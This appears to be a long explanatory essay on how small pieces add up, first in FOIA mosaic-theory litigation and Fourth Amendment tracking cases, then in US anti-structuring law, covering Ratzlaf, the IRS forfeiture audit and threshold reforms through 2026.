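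The decision considerably widened mosaic theory, because the government withheld the detainees' names without claiming that they were classified. The Army's ratings, by contrast, had to meet the written standards for classification, and at least one official had to vouch that they did.

### The one known experiment

The FBI once tested what people could learn by combining released records, in an exercise it called Operation Mosaic. William Webster, then the bureau's director, described the test in a 1982 article, which the D.C. Circuit summarises in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. Webster argued that a requester could learn about sensitive sources or investigations by combining innocuous FOIA releases with other releases or with personal knowledge. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in organised crime and foreign counterintelligence.

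Nobody seems to have published the results of the test. Jennifer Gradecki, a researcher, asked the FBI for its records of the test, and the FBI replied that it had no documents matching her request. *Operation Mosaic* (Gradecki, 2016) states that none of the test's details or results had ever become public.

Without the results, we can't know how strong the evidence was. A good version of the test would give analysts a set of released records, ask them to name the informants, and compare their answers with the FBI's files. The number of wrong names would matter as much as the number of right ones. If the analysts named fifty people and only three were informants, the records would be a poor guide to informants, but they would still be dangerous in the hands of a gangster willing to act without proof.

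Webster had made that last point to Congress in 1979, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Freedom of Information Act* (1981). About 16% of the FBI's requests came from prisoners, up from 6% fifteen months earlier, and Webster believed many of them wanted to identify whoever had informed on them. Requesters were pooling what they received, and one organised crime group had made a concerted effort to find sources. An FBI employee deciding what to black out could not know what a requester already knew.

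Webster also told the committee that, as far as the FBI knew, no informant had suffered physical harm because of a release. He could, however, document that people had become reluctant to talk to the FBI because they feared it might have to disclose what they said. The committee's chairman noted that the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found it impossible to measure the total effect of the disclosure laws on the FBI's investigations.

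There is some reason to suspect the test was partly meant to persuade. Later in 1979, Webster sent Congress proposals to amend FOIA. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of a trial court's ruling, describes Operation Mosaic as a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s.

That ruling came in a lawsuit by Ryan Shapiro, who had also asked the FBI for its records of the test, Operation Mosaic. The FBI said it had found none. Shapiro then requested the records of how the FBI had handled his request, which included a spreadsheet listing 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. The FBI said that, on closer inspection, the files were either irrelevant or destroyed. It also used mosaic theory to withhold some file numbers, arguing that someone could combine them with public information to learn private facts about its employees. The trial judge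 accepted this argument.

In December 2019 the D.C. Circuit found that the FBI had not adequately explained why files it first marked as responsive were irrelevant, or how it knew that others no longer existed. A separate search for the words "Operation Mosaic" had produced five hits. Two concerned a human trafficking case involving a business with "Mosaic" in its name, and Shapiro did not want them. The FBI said only that the other three contained "counterintelligence and organized crime information", the two fields Webster had singled out. The appeals court sent the case back for a fuller explanation. It demanded more detail about a search for old files than courts had often demanded about mosaic claims.

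### Valid, but hard to disprove

David Pozen made the best-known criticism of these cases as a law student in 2005. In the abstract reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies and courts have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and invite abuse. He wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely.

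Almost any fact could help somebody who knows enough other facts. An agency that doesn't have to identify those other facts can claim this even about a lunch menu. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Pozen said this makes the theory attractive to an agency that knows its other reasons for secrecy are weak.

The worst case Pozen described was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used mosaic theory to close a whole category of deportation hearings after September 11, without considering each hearing separately. The court said it could not itself see the mosaic. Pozen found this crazy, and asked why a court should be less able to see the mosaic than anybody else. One reason is that the agency may hold pieces the judge has never seen, but it could show them to the judge in private, as the NSA did in *Halkin*.

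At that time Pozen knew of only one FOIA case in which a mosaic claim had failed. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants without immediately telling the people searched. The government argued that criminals could study the pattern and adjust. The judge examined whether this was realistic, decided it was not, and ordered the release. Pozen thought other courts should examine mosaic claims the same way. A judge can respect an agency's expertise and still ask it to explain how releasing a document would lead to harm. The Army could do this in *Taylor*, and the CIA could do it for the institutions in *Sims*, but for the lawyers' bills the CIA offered only a general possibility.

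Jaffer argues in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the controversy is about what people use the mosaic effect to justify. The government has used it to withhold records, to stop people from speaking and to justify collecting information about them. Small facts can combine, but that does not settle whether the benefits of any of these practices outweigh the harms.

The case for deference is stronger than Pozen's examples suggest. In *Is There Still a "Sound Legal Basis"?*, Anderson defended the detainee decision in 2003, arguing that security agencies know more than judges about what an enemy could use. A judge who wrongly upholds secrecy can also reverse course when someone asks again, while a wrongly ordered release can't be undone. Even Anderson, an Air Force captain and law student, thought courts should require agencies to give at least a minimal explanation and make a reasonable effort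 to separate out what they could safely release.

The disagreement is partly about whether courts insist on that minimum. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) graded the quality of agencies' submissions to courts in Exemption 1 cases. Courts upheld the government's claim 76.2% of the time even when the submission was substandard, and the quality of the submission had no statistically significant effect on who won.

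The study covers all kinds of Exemption 1 claims, so it does not show how courts treat mosaic claims. A bad explanation also does not prove that a document was harmless, since a busy official may write a poor affidavit about a real secret. But if good and bad explanations succeed in court about equally often, agencies have little reason to write good ones, and the government's long record of winning is weak evidence that its claims were true.

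In another case Perlin describes, *The Washington Post* had asked for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the court appointed a special master to review a sample of what the Defense Department had withheld. The department then reconsidered and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

### The same argument against the government

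Until 2010, mosaic theory mainly helped the government in court. That year the D.C. Circuit used it against the police in *United States v. Maynard*. Officers had tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. No single trip was private, since anyone may watch a car on a public road, but the court held that the month of trips taken together was. It supported this with the sentence from *Sims* about trivial facts.

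The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the narrower ground that the officers had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices indicated in separate opinions that long tracking could invade privacy even if the police attached nothing. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought the tracking had surely become a search before the four-week mark, but declined to say exactly when. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's location records. It left open whether they need one for a shorter period.

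Orin Kerr objects that nobody can say how much surveillance is too much. Judges have to choose a number of days and decide what to count together. Two days of GPS tracking and three days of phone records might be one search or two, and it is unclear whether it should matter if different police forces collected them. If officers know that seven days of records require a warrant, they also have an obvious reason to ask for only six.

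Kerr's objection is serious, but it applies to most thresholds. The $10,000 limit is also arbitrary, and banks manage because Congress and the Treasury told them the number in advance. Police have a harder time because they may learn only years later, when a judge throws out their evidence, that they collected data for a day too long.

### Cheaper mosaics

The older cases rest on the assumption that combining information takes skill. The CIA's argument about legal bills depended on a "trained intelligence analyst", and the Fourth Circuit imagined a reader with a broad view of the scene. Intelligence services have long employed such people. WNYC Studios reported in 2005 that US intelligence had just opened a centre to collect freely available information, including slogans on T-shirts.

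AI gives the same kind of help to people who could never have hired an analyst. Seldon, in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, describes a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Simmons argues that AI can combine seemingly unrelated data from many FOIA releases to reveal sensitive information, such as patterns in how law enforcement operates. People can make large or carefully planned requests over time without having to tell agencies why they want the records.

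That last rule largely prevents an intent test, because an official who does not ask about a requester's purpose cannot easily refuse someone for deliberately splitting a request. The rule is worth keeping, because journalists and researchers also make long series of related requests, often about agencies that would welcome a reason to refuse them. Simmons works for an agency that has to answer such requests, so she may overstate the danger, though she also knows the data.

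Simmons recommends that agencies use AI tools to assess the risk before they release anything. An agency could, in effect, repeat Operation Mosaic for each important release. It would give a model the document and the related public records, see whether the model could work out the secret, and then repeat the test without the document. If the model succeeded only with the document, the agency would have definite evidence to show a judge in private. A failure would prove less, since a better model might succeed next year, but it would still count against the agency's claim, which very little has done so far.

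## How does the law against splitting cash deposits work?

Prosecutors who charge someone with structuring have to prove the person's purpose, which officials who answer records requests can seldom ask about. The offence is in section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Under a separate aggregate test, in the *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must combine one business day's cash transactions if it knows that they are by or for the same person.

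### What the bank adds up

All of a bank's branches in the country count as one bank, so splitting cash between branches doesn't avoid a report. Deposits made at night or over a weekend or holiday count as arriving on the next business day. If someone drops $9,000 into the night safe on Saturday and brings another $9,000 to the counter on Monday, the bank counts $18,000 as received on Monday. Banks total cash in and cash out separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal on the same day don't require a report.

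Using several accounts doesn't get around the rule either, because it depends on the person, not the account. FinCEN applied it in a ruling on a customer with cash deposits in three accounts, one of them for a wholesale food business.

The bank has to add up only the transactions it knows about. In another ruling, FinCEN considered a money transfer company whose customer handed cash to one agent and, on the same day, gave a second agent $7,000 to wire to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both, so it had to combine them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section for casinos is more explicit, and treats a casino as knowing whatever any of its employees learns on the job, including from its books and records.

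This requirement has a weakness, since a bank that never compares its tellers' records will have less to report. But without it, a bank would break the law whenever three strangers deposited one person's cash without saying whose it was.

A bank can still be convicted for ignoring obvious evidence of a reportable transaction. According to Quimbee's summary of *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, James McDonough withdrew cash from the Bank of New England 31 times over several months. Each time he took more than $10,000 by cashing two to four smaller cheques at once. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank argued that it had no warning that several small cheques could count as one reportable withdrawal, but the appeals court upheld the conviction.

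### Four cases

Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 in cash at one branch of a bank and $4,000 at another branch on the same day. Under the aggregate test, the bank must report the $13,000 total once it knows that both deposits are by or for the same person, and it would be hard for the bank to deny knowing this if both went into the same account. The customer has committed a crime only if they used two branches to avoid the report. If the $4,000 had gone to a different bank, neither bank would have had to file a report, because each counts only its own transactions, and only the intent test could apply.

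Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 in cash on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report. As with Jane's two cheques, only the intent test applies, and the customer is guilty of structuring. The official definition covers cash transactions of any amount, on one or more days, at one or more institutions. FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators, quotes it for bank examiners in *Appendix G*.

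If a shopkeeper who has never heard of the rule makes the same two deposits, neither test applies, because nobody can act for the purpose of evading a report without knowing that it exists. A shopkeeper who knows about the report, but banks each day's takings only because the shop has always done so, also lacks that purpose and so isn't guilty either.

Suppose a man divides $27,000 in cash among three friends, who each deposit $9,000 into his account on the same day. The aggregate test covers transactions by or on behalf of the same person, so a bank that knows the money is his must report $27,000. If the friends instead go to three different banks, no bank has anything to report. Either way, the man is guilty of structuring if he meant to avoid a report. A friend is also guilty if he knows the plan and shares its purpose, but not if he thinks he is just running an errand.

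### How splitting became a crime

The reports go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The law allowed the Treasury to require a report from anyone who took part in a large cash transaction, but the Treasury required one only from the bank. Until 1986, no law specifically forbade customers to split a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid the report.

The government knew about the gap. In 1981 the Comptroller General, who audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Treasury had known of flaws in its regulations since 1975. The Treasury promised a congressional committee in 1977 that it would revise them, but did not do so until July 1980, and the revised regulations still did not address multiple transactions. An instruction to add up a customer's transactions for the day appeared on the reporting form but not in the regulations.

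Prosecutors therefore charged customers under two general laws. One forbids concealing a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device". The other forbids deliberately causing an act that would be an offence if done directly. Prosecutors argued that a customer who split a transaction had caused the bank not to inform the government.

This worked against Oscar Tobon-Builes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he was charged with using about $185,200 in cash to buy about 21 cashier's cheques (cheques a bank draws on its own funds), each for less than $10,000, under various names, some of them false. Judge Gibson's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit (1983) records that a jury convicted him of concealment. Tobon-Builes argued that he couldn't have concealed anything illegally because he had no duty to report. The court disagreed, holding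 that it was enough that he had known about the banks' duty and had split his transactions to stop them from filing.

The false names make this case easier than most, because using one looks like concealment even to someone who doesn't object to splitting. The First Circuit (1985) considered a clearer example of splitting in *United States v. Anzalone*. On November 13, 1980, the defendant bought three cheques for $8,500 each from one bank. Between November 18 and December 1, he bought nine more on separate dates, worth $75,000 in total. All twelve went to a stockbroker to pay for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official. The bank reported none of the purchases, and the government charged the defendant but not the bank.

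The court reversed his conviction. It reasoned that people must have fair warning of what is criminal, and that neither the act nor the regulations required a customer to tell the bank that separate purchases belonged together. The court said that if the government wanted to impose such a duty, it should do so "in plain language".

A concurring judge thought the first day's purchases were different from the later ones. On November 13, Anzalone bought $25,500 of cheques from three tellers at two branches. The bank already had a duty to add those purchases up, and he may have been trying to keep it from noticing. His later purchases never created that duty, so he had nothing to conceal. The judge could not see why anyone should go to jail for buying a second cheque on Tuesday instead of Monday. This is a sensible reading of the old law, but it left about three-quarters of Anzalone's money outside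 the law's scope.

Other appeals courts were just as divided. A later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice lists the Second, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits as holding customers liable, and the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth as refusing to. For a time, conduct that was legal in Boston, in the First Circuit, could therefore be a crime in New York, in the Second.

Congress settled the matter in October 1986 by enacting section 5324. Its first two parts forbid causing a bank to omit a required report or to file a false one, which roughly covers the concurring judge's case of concealing a duty. The third part forbids structuring itself. A Senate committee said this would apply whether or not any single transaction was reportable. In its example, someone who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days, would be liable if the purpose was to keep any bank from filing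 a report. Someone who did the same for any other reason would not be liable. Nor would someone who split $2,000 into four $500 transactions, since $2,000 doesn't require a report in the first place.

### The gambler's defence

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him the casino had to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without reporting it. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

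The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. So he bought $9,500 cheques, each from a different bank, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more cheques.

Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but said he hadn't known that splitting was illegal. The penalties at the time applied to a person "willfully violating" the law, and he argued that nobody could willfully violate a law without knowing about it. Ten appeals courts had rejected this reading, but in January 1994 the Supreme Court accepted it by 5 votes to 4 and reversed his conviction.

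Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued partly from the statute's wording that Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so the word "willfully" in the penalty clause would add nothing if that purpose were enough to make a violation willful. Justice Blackmun replied that the word would still have an effect, because the same clause covered several other reporting duties, some of which did not mention purpose. He also relied on the old principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse.

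Ginsburg also argued that splitting isn't obviously wrong. A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law often allows people to stay under a threshold on purpose. In 1873 the Supreme Court had said that a man who owed $20 could pay with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more.

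Blackmun thought the comparison with tax failed because tax law has many thresholds, and people who arrange their affairs around them don't defeat its purpose. A currency transaction report exists only to give the government information, and someone who splits a transaction to avoid the report deprives the government of all that information. That is a good reason to ban splitting, but it doesn't show that people know about the ban. Someone might easily know that banks report large deposits without guessing that making two small ones instead could be a felony.

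Ratzlaf himself seems unlikely to have been confused about the law, but a simple warning could have reduced confusion among others. In 1988 the Treasury proposed making banks tell their customers that structuring was illegal, but it withdrew the proposal the next year. The warning would also have made it much easier for prosecutors to prove what customers knew.

Blackmun predicted that the decision would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg thought juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct, as they did for other offences. Blackmun's prediction was more accurate in the short run. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, agents who had closed their investigations generally had no evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Courts also applied the decision retroactively,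 and a large number of people with earlier convictions filed petitions.

Congress reversed the result of *Ratzlaf* within nine months. An amendment that took effect on September 23, 1994 gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that *Ratzlaf* may still govern other financial offences whose definitions include the word.

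### What a prosecutor has to prove now

To convict someone of structuring, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant structured a cash transaction, tried to, or helped someone else to, and did so to evade a reporting requirement. The prosecutor must therefore prove that the defendant knew about the requirement, but no longer has to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

It also doesn't matter why the defendant wanted to avoid the report. Ginsburg's business owner, who only wanted to reduce the risk of an audit, is now probably guilty. The government had conceded at oral argument that its reading would cover her. Blackmun was less sure, because a person who makes frequent deposits for a genuine business reason isn't structuring. But she split her deposits to avoid the report.

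Attempting to split a deposit to avoid the reporting rule is also a crime, so someone who pays in the first $9,000 of $27,000 and plans to bring the rest on later days can be guilty before making a second deposit. The offence also covers lawfully earned money, such as the takings of a legitimate business. The government never claimed that Ratzlaf had obtained his cash illegally.

Proving why a customer split deposits is the hard part, and prosecutors usually have to infer the purpose. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council warns bank examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. It tells them to consider the nature of the transactions, the account's history and what else the bank knows about the customer.

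An investigator can't tell from deposit slips alone whether a run of cash deposits at or under $10,000 is suspicious, because that depends on the business's history of daily takings. As a rough calculation, suppose a restaurant takes more than $10,000 in cash on one day in four, and its owner says that each deposit is a full day's takings. If the days are independent, the chance that 15 deposits in a row would all stay at or under the limit is 0.75^15, or about 1.3%, which is low enough to call for an explanation. But if the restaurant never takes more than $9,900 in a day, the chance is 100%, and the same 15 deposits are no evidence of structuring.

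Conduct around the transaction can be better evidence than the amounts. Ratzlaf's cancelled purchases are hard to explain unless he was avoiding the report, and the banks' warnings show that he knew about it. Some defendants admit their purpose. Two Justice Department lawyers told the Senate that the defendants' statements in *Anzalone* and two similar cases showed that they had split their transactions to evade the reports. Investigators can also find traces of splitting from before the money reached the bank. The FFIEC describes batches of money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, each batch totalling less than $10,000 or $3,000. The lower figure matters because a bank must check a customer's identity before selling cashier's cheques or money orders for $3,000 or more in cash.

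The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine. It rises to ten years and a doubled fine if the defendant was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The second condition adds a test of the total amount to an offence based on intent. Structuring more than $100,000 in a year does not automatically bring the higher penalty, because the statute requires a pattern of illegal activity. But the statute says "any illegal activity", which a prosecutor could read to include the structuring itself. On that reading, eleven deposits of $9,500 within a year would be enough, because they total $104,500.

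Congress extended the offence in 1992 to people who split cash to avoid declaring it at the border, and in 2001 to people who split large cash payments to avoid a report by a shop or other business that isn't a bank.

### What each rule misses alone

Requiring banks to add up each customer's cheques for the day would have produced a report on the $25,500 Anzalone spent on November 13, but not on his other $75,000. It would have missed all of Ratzlaf's first $76,000, because he bought each cheque from a different bank. Congress could have required banks to add up each customer's transactions nationwide over a month, but every bank would then have needed to know what its customers were doing at every other bank.

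An intent test alone would leave the government without much of the information it wants. An honest customer who deposits $27,000 through three tellers in one day hasn't structured anything, but the government still wants a report because it can't tell in advance which customers are honest. If the customer is a drug dealer, the report is supposed to help investigators find the dealer, so it can't wait for a prosecution that might come years later or never. Tellers would also have to decide what a customer was thinking before they knew whether to file a form.

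The two rules also make each other easier to apply. The intent test covers customers who come back the next day to avoid a report, so the aggregate test can be limited to one day and one bank, which spares many honest businesses a report. Since the aggregate test covers the easiest kind of splitting, anyone who wants to avoid a report on a large sum has to do something more elaborate, such as driving from bank to bank in a casino's limousine. A jury can interpret that much more easily than three visits to the same counter.

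## Whom did the law against splitting deposits catch?

In the early 2010s, the law mostly caught people who had obtained their money legally. The best evidence is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general's office that oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It examined civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property it connects with a crime without convicting the owner or even bringing charges. To keep the money in a structuring case, the government has to show only that structuring more likely than not occurred.

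IRS records listed 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the agency had used civil forfeiture mainly because of structuring. The auditors picked 306 at random and dropped five that didn't fit. In 23 of the remaining 301, they couldn't tell where the money came from or whether there was other illegal activity. Of the other 278, they found an illegal source or other illegal activity in 26, or 9%. The money in the other 252 appeared to be lawful. The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of those, which left 231 cases with no evidence of any offence except structuring. The government kept $17.1 million from them.

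Some of those 231 owners had probably broken tax law without anyone finding out, because the IRS seldom checked. Only five of the 301 cases showed any sign of a civil tax audit. The auditors obtained records of 229 interviews with owners, and in 39 of them the owner admitted wanting to keep transactions from the government, including one who "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar." Even so, the IRS's manual describes the seizure programme as a way to break up criminal enterprises, and in most of these cases nobody showed that a criminal enterprise existed.

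### Seize first, ask later

Agents usually started from bank records. They listed the suspicious transactions in a sworn statement, got a warrant from a judge, seized the money and only then spoke to the owner. Of 235 warrant applications and similar documents, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, but only six showed any sign that agents had used an interview with the owner to justify the seizure. The IRS said it often seized first so that owners couldn't move the money. That is a real risk, but seizing first meant that judges approved seizures without hearing the owner's explanation, even though the offence depends on the owner's purpose.

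In 54 of the 229 interviews, owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as depositing ordinary takings, withdrawing cash to buy stock, or staying under $10,000 because of an insurance policy. The auditors could confirm in only 11 of those cases that agents had considered or checked the explanation.

Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, became the best-known owner to lose money this way when The New York Times reported her case in October 2014. The IRS had taken about $33,000 from her account the year before. She said her mother had advised her to keep deposits under $10,000 to save the bank paperwork, and that she hadn't thought it had anything to do with the IRS. Prosecutors dropped the case that December. Her explanation is sympathetic but a weak legal defence, because someone who keeps deposits small to spare the bank a form is arguably still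 avoiding the report on purpose.

How much money an owner lost often had little to do with how guilty the owner seemed. A car dealership denied structuring and said it routinely deposited less than $10,000 as a business practice. It lost all of the roughly $262,000 that agents seized. There was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit, but agents returned $450,000 of the $500,000 they seized from him.

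Only one owner in the 252 lawful-money cases reached a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Litigation was expensive, and owners might reasonably have feared that it would provoke a prosecution. In at least 37 cases, the settlement appeared to include a promise by the government not to prosecute. State and local agencies had a financial reason to look for these cases, since they could ask for up to 80% of the money forfeited in investigations they had joined.

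### What a run of small deposits predicts

The audit suggests that a pattern of small transactions is fairly good evidence that someone is deliberately staying under the threshold, but poor evidence of anything worse. In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner both knew that transactions over $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted keeping below that amount. This falls short of admitting to structuring, because a shopkeeper with a $10,000 insurance limit could truthfully say both things. Investigators found an illegal source, other illegal activity or a tax violation in only 47 of 278 cases (17%).

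The true share of owners with something worse to hide may be higher than 17%, partly because the IRS did so few tax audits. The sample also leaves out criminal forfeitures, which may have involved more serious offenders. But agents had already chosen these cases as worth pursuing, so the share among all customers who make such deposits could be much lower.

In 29% of the 235 documents, some of the listed transactions were over $10,000, though someone trying to avoid a report would be expected to stay below that amount. In another overlapping or separate group, 37% of the documents, the bank had applied the aggregate test, adding up transactions from the same day, and filed a report. The government therefore already had information about those customers, and agents used their failed attempts at splitting as grounds to take the money.

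### The reforms of 2014 and 2019

On October 17, 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money over structuring alone, except in "exceptional circumstances" and with a senior official's approval. The policy did not define exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy the following March. IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and then fell to 22 in fiscal 2015. When the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed 28 investigations from fiscal 2015, it judged the government's actions inconsistent with the IRS policy in five and found no evidence of compliance in another three.

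A few months before the new policy was announced, the IRS seized about $107,000 from Lyndon McLellan, who ran a convenience store in North Carolina. By his account, a bank teller had advised his niece, who made the deposits, that smaller ones meant less paperwork. Despite the new policy, prosecutors didn't drop the case until May 2015.

In 2016 the IRS began writing to people who had lost money under this law since October 2009, inviting them to ask for it back. It had sent about 1,861 letters and received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. The auditors thought the IRS should simply return the money in the 231 cases, because people who had faced possible prosecution might not want to deal with the agency again.

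The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 turned the policy into law. Under the act, the IRS can seize property for structuring only if it has evidence that the property came from an illegal source, or that someone structured the funds to conceal a crime other than structuring. Owners can also demand a prompt court hearing. But the act restricts only the IRS, and it did not change the crime itself, which still has a broad intent test.

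### The case for the offence

The IRS denied that its seizures had been unlawful. Richard Weber, then its chief of criminal investigation, replied in a letter quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* that the law "does not differentiate between legal or illegal sources". He was right, but a better argument for making structuring a crime is that the law helps investigators find other crimes.

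Many law enforcement officials told Congress's auditors that criminals know banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and that their efforts to avoid the report make them easier to catch (Government Accountability Office, *Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report, which describes the customer's behaviour. A drug dealer with $50,000 in cash can therefore deposit it all at once and trigger a currency transaction report, or split it and risk a suspicious activity report.

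Banks and other firms file many reports of suspected structuring. From 2019 to 2023, they recorded more than 900,000 instances a year. In 2023, over 500,000 of the roughly 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, about one in nine, concerned structuring below the threshold. The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony by a critic of the reporting system, lists transactions below $10,000 among the most common reasons for filing. Law enforcement agencies do use the structuring reports, and accessed them through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

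Convictions for structuring itself seem to be rare. TRAC, a Syracuse University research centre that tracks federal enforcement, listed four convictions under the U.S. Code's section on structuring for fiscal 2026, as of July. In an older TRAC table of IRS criminal matters, the section accounts for 36 of 1,122 entries, against 191 for tax evasion. TRAC's *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2025* shows one case that month with structuring as the lead charge and 17 with money laundering. Counts of lead charges miss people charged with both structuring and something more serious, so the offence may matter more than it appears from these numbers.

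IRS (2026) makes the strongest claims for currency transaction reports. Of the criminal investigations the agency opened in fiscal 2025, 66.8% had a main subject who appeared in such a report. In 89.1% of those investigations, at least one report came from a bank adding several transactions together. This suggests the aggregate test produces much of the information investigators find on file.

But finding a report about a suspect doesn't mean that the report helped the investigation. Firms file around 20 million currency transaction reports a year, so many business owners will have one whether or not they have done anything wrong. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, only 11.7% of the investigations began with any report under the Bank Secrecy Act, and 9.2% of those began with a currency transaction report, or about one investigation in a hundred. The IRS also cites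 a 98% conviction rate in cases that used the reports, but it doesn't give the rate for cases that did not.

In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies called currency transaction reports important, but 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. From 2014 to 2023, agencies accessed only 5.4% of currency transaction reports through FinCEN's portal. That low share is weaker evidence against the reports than it seems, because investigators search them as a database and nobody knows in advance which ones they will need. FinCEN (2025) counted more than 2.3 million searches of its Bank Secrecy Act data in fiscal 2024.

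### A threshold from 1972

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Rising prices have therefore lowered it in real terms. Prices rose by a factor of about 7.3 between 1972 and 2023, so by 2023 banks were reporting transactions worth as little as about $1,370 in 1972 money. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880.

Filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably contributed, but banks' software also got better at finding transactions to add up. A threshold adjusted for inflation would have removed at least 90% of reports in every year since 2014, and a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% in 2023. FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs about $3.40 to file, while some banks estimate $10 to $81.

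Keeping the threshold fixed while prices rise also makes the intent test harder to apply. More ordinary restaurants and shops take close to $10,000 in a day or a week, so more of them make deposits that look like structuring. More customers also have a reason to avoid the form. Many bank representatives told GAO that some people cancel or split a transaction because they are uncomfortable giving personal information. The bank may then have to file a suspicious activity report, which also contains personal information.

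Most investigators want to keep the threshold where it is. An estimated 76% of agencies thought raising it would hurt their ability to fight crime. Agencies are only somewhat less likely to look up a smaller report than a larger one. In fiscal 2023, they accessed about 2.2% of the reports under $50,000 that firms had filed since 2014, and 3.4% of those over $50,000. The IRS says 46% of its investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a report under $20,000. It doesn't say how many of those people also had a larger report, which firms would still have had to file under a $20,000 threshold.

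### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators issued guidance that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must have some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the currency report. This is consistent with the 2017 audit, in which the amounts alone had been a poor guide to serious wrongdoing.

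The same month, a bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $30,000 and adjusting it for inflation every five years. The Treasury proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026. Roland (2026) reported in July, in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, that FinCEN's director had told Congress that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds, but that a related rule proposal did not include an increase. By September, according to PYMNTS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering increases that would depend on how long a bank had known its customer. That would help a restaurant with decades of ordinary deposits, but it would also make old accounts more useful to criminals. In early December 2026 the threshold was still $10,000.

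Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported in November 2026 that FinCEN had also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to lower a different threshold and collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers.

Near the Mexican border, however, FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transfer firms. In March 2025 it ordered those in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions over $200, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). A federal court issued a temporary restraining order against the measure, and in September FinCEN issued a new order with a $1,000 threshold.

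The latest version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico, but exempts some Texas businesses that have won court injunctions. The law against structuring applies to reports required by such orders, and FinCEN encourages businesses to report customers who try to evade the $1,000 threshold. A person there who sends relatives $1,200 in cash as two $600 payments to avoid the report could therefore be committing a federal crime.

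## How do other laws count split activity together?

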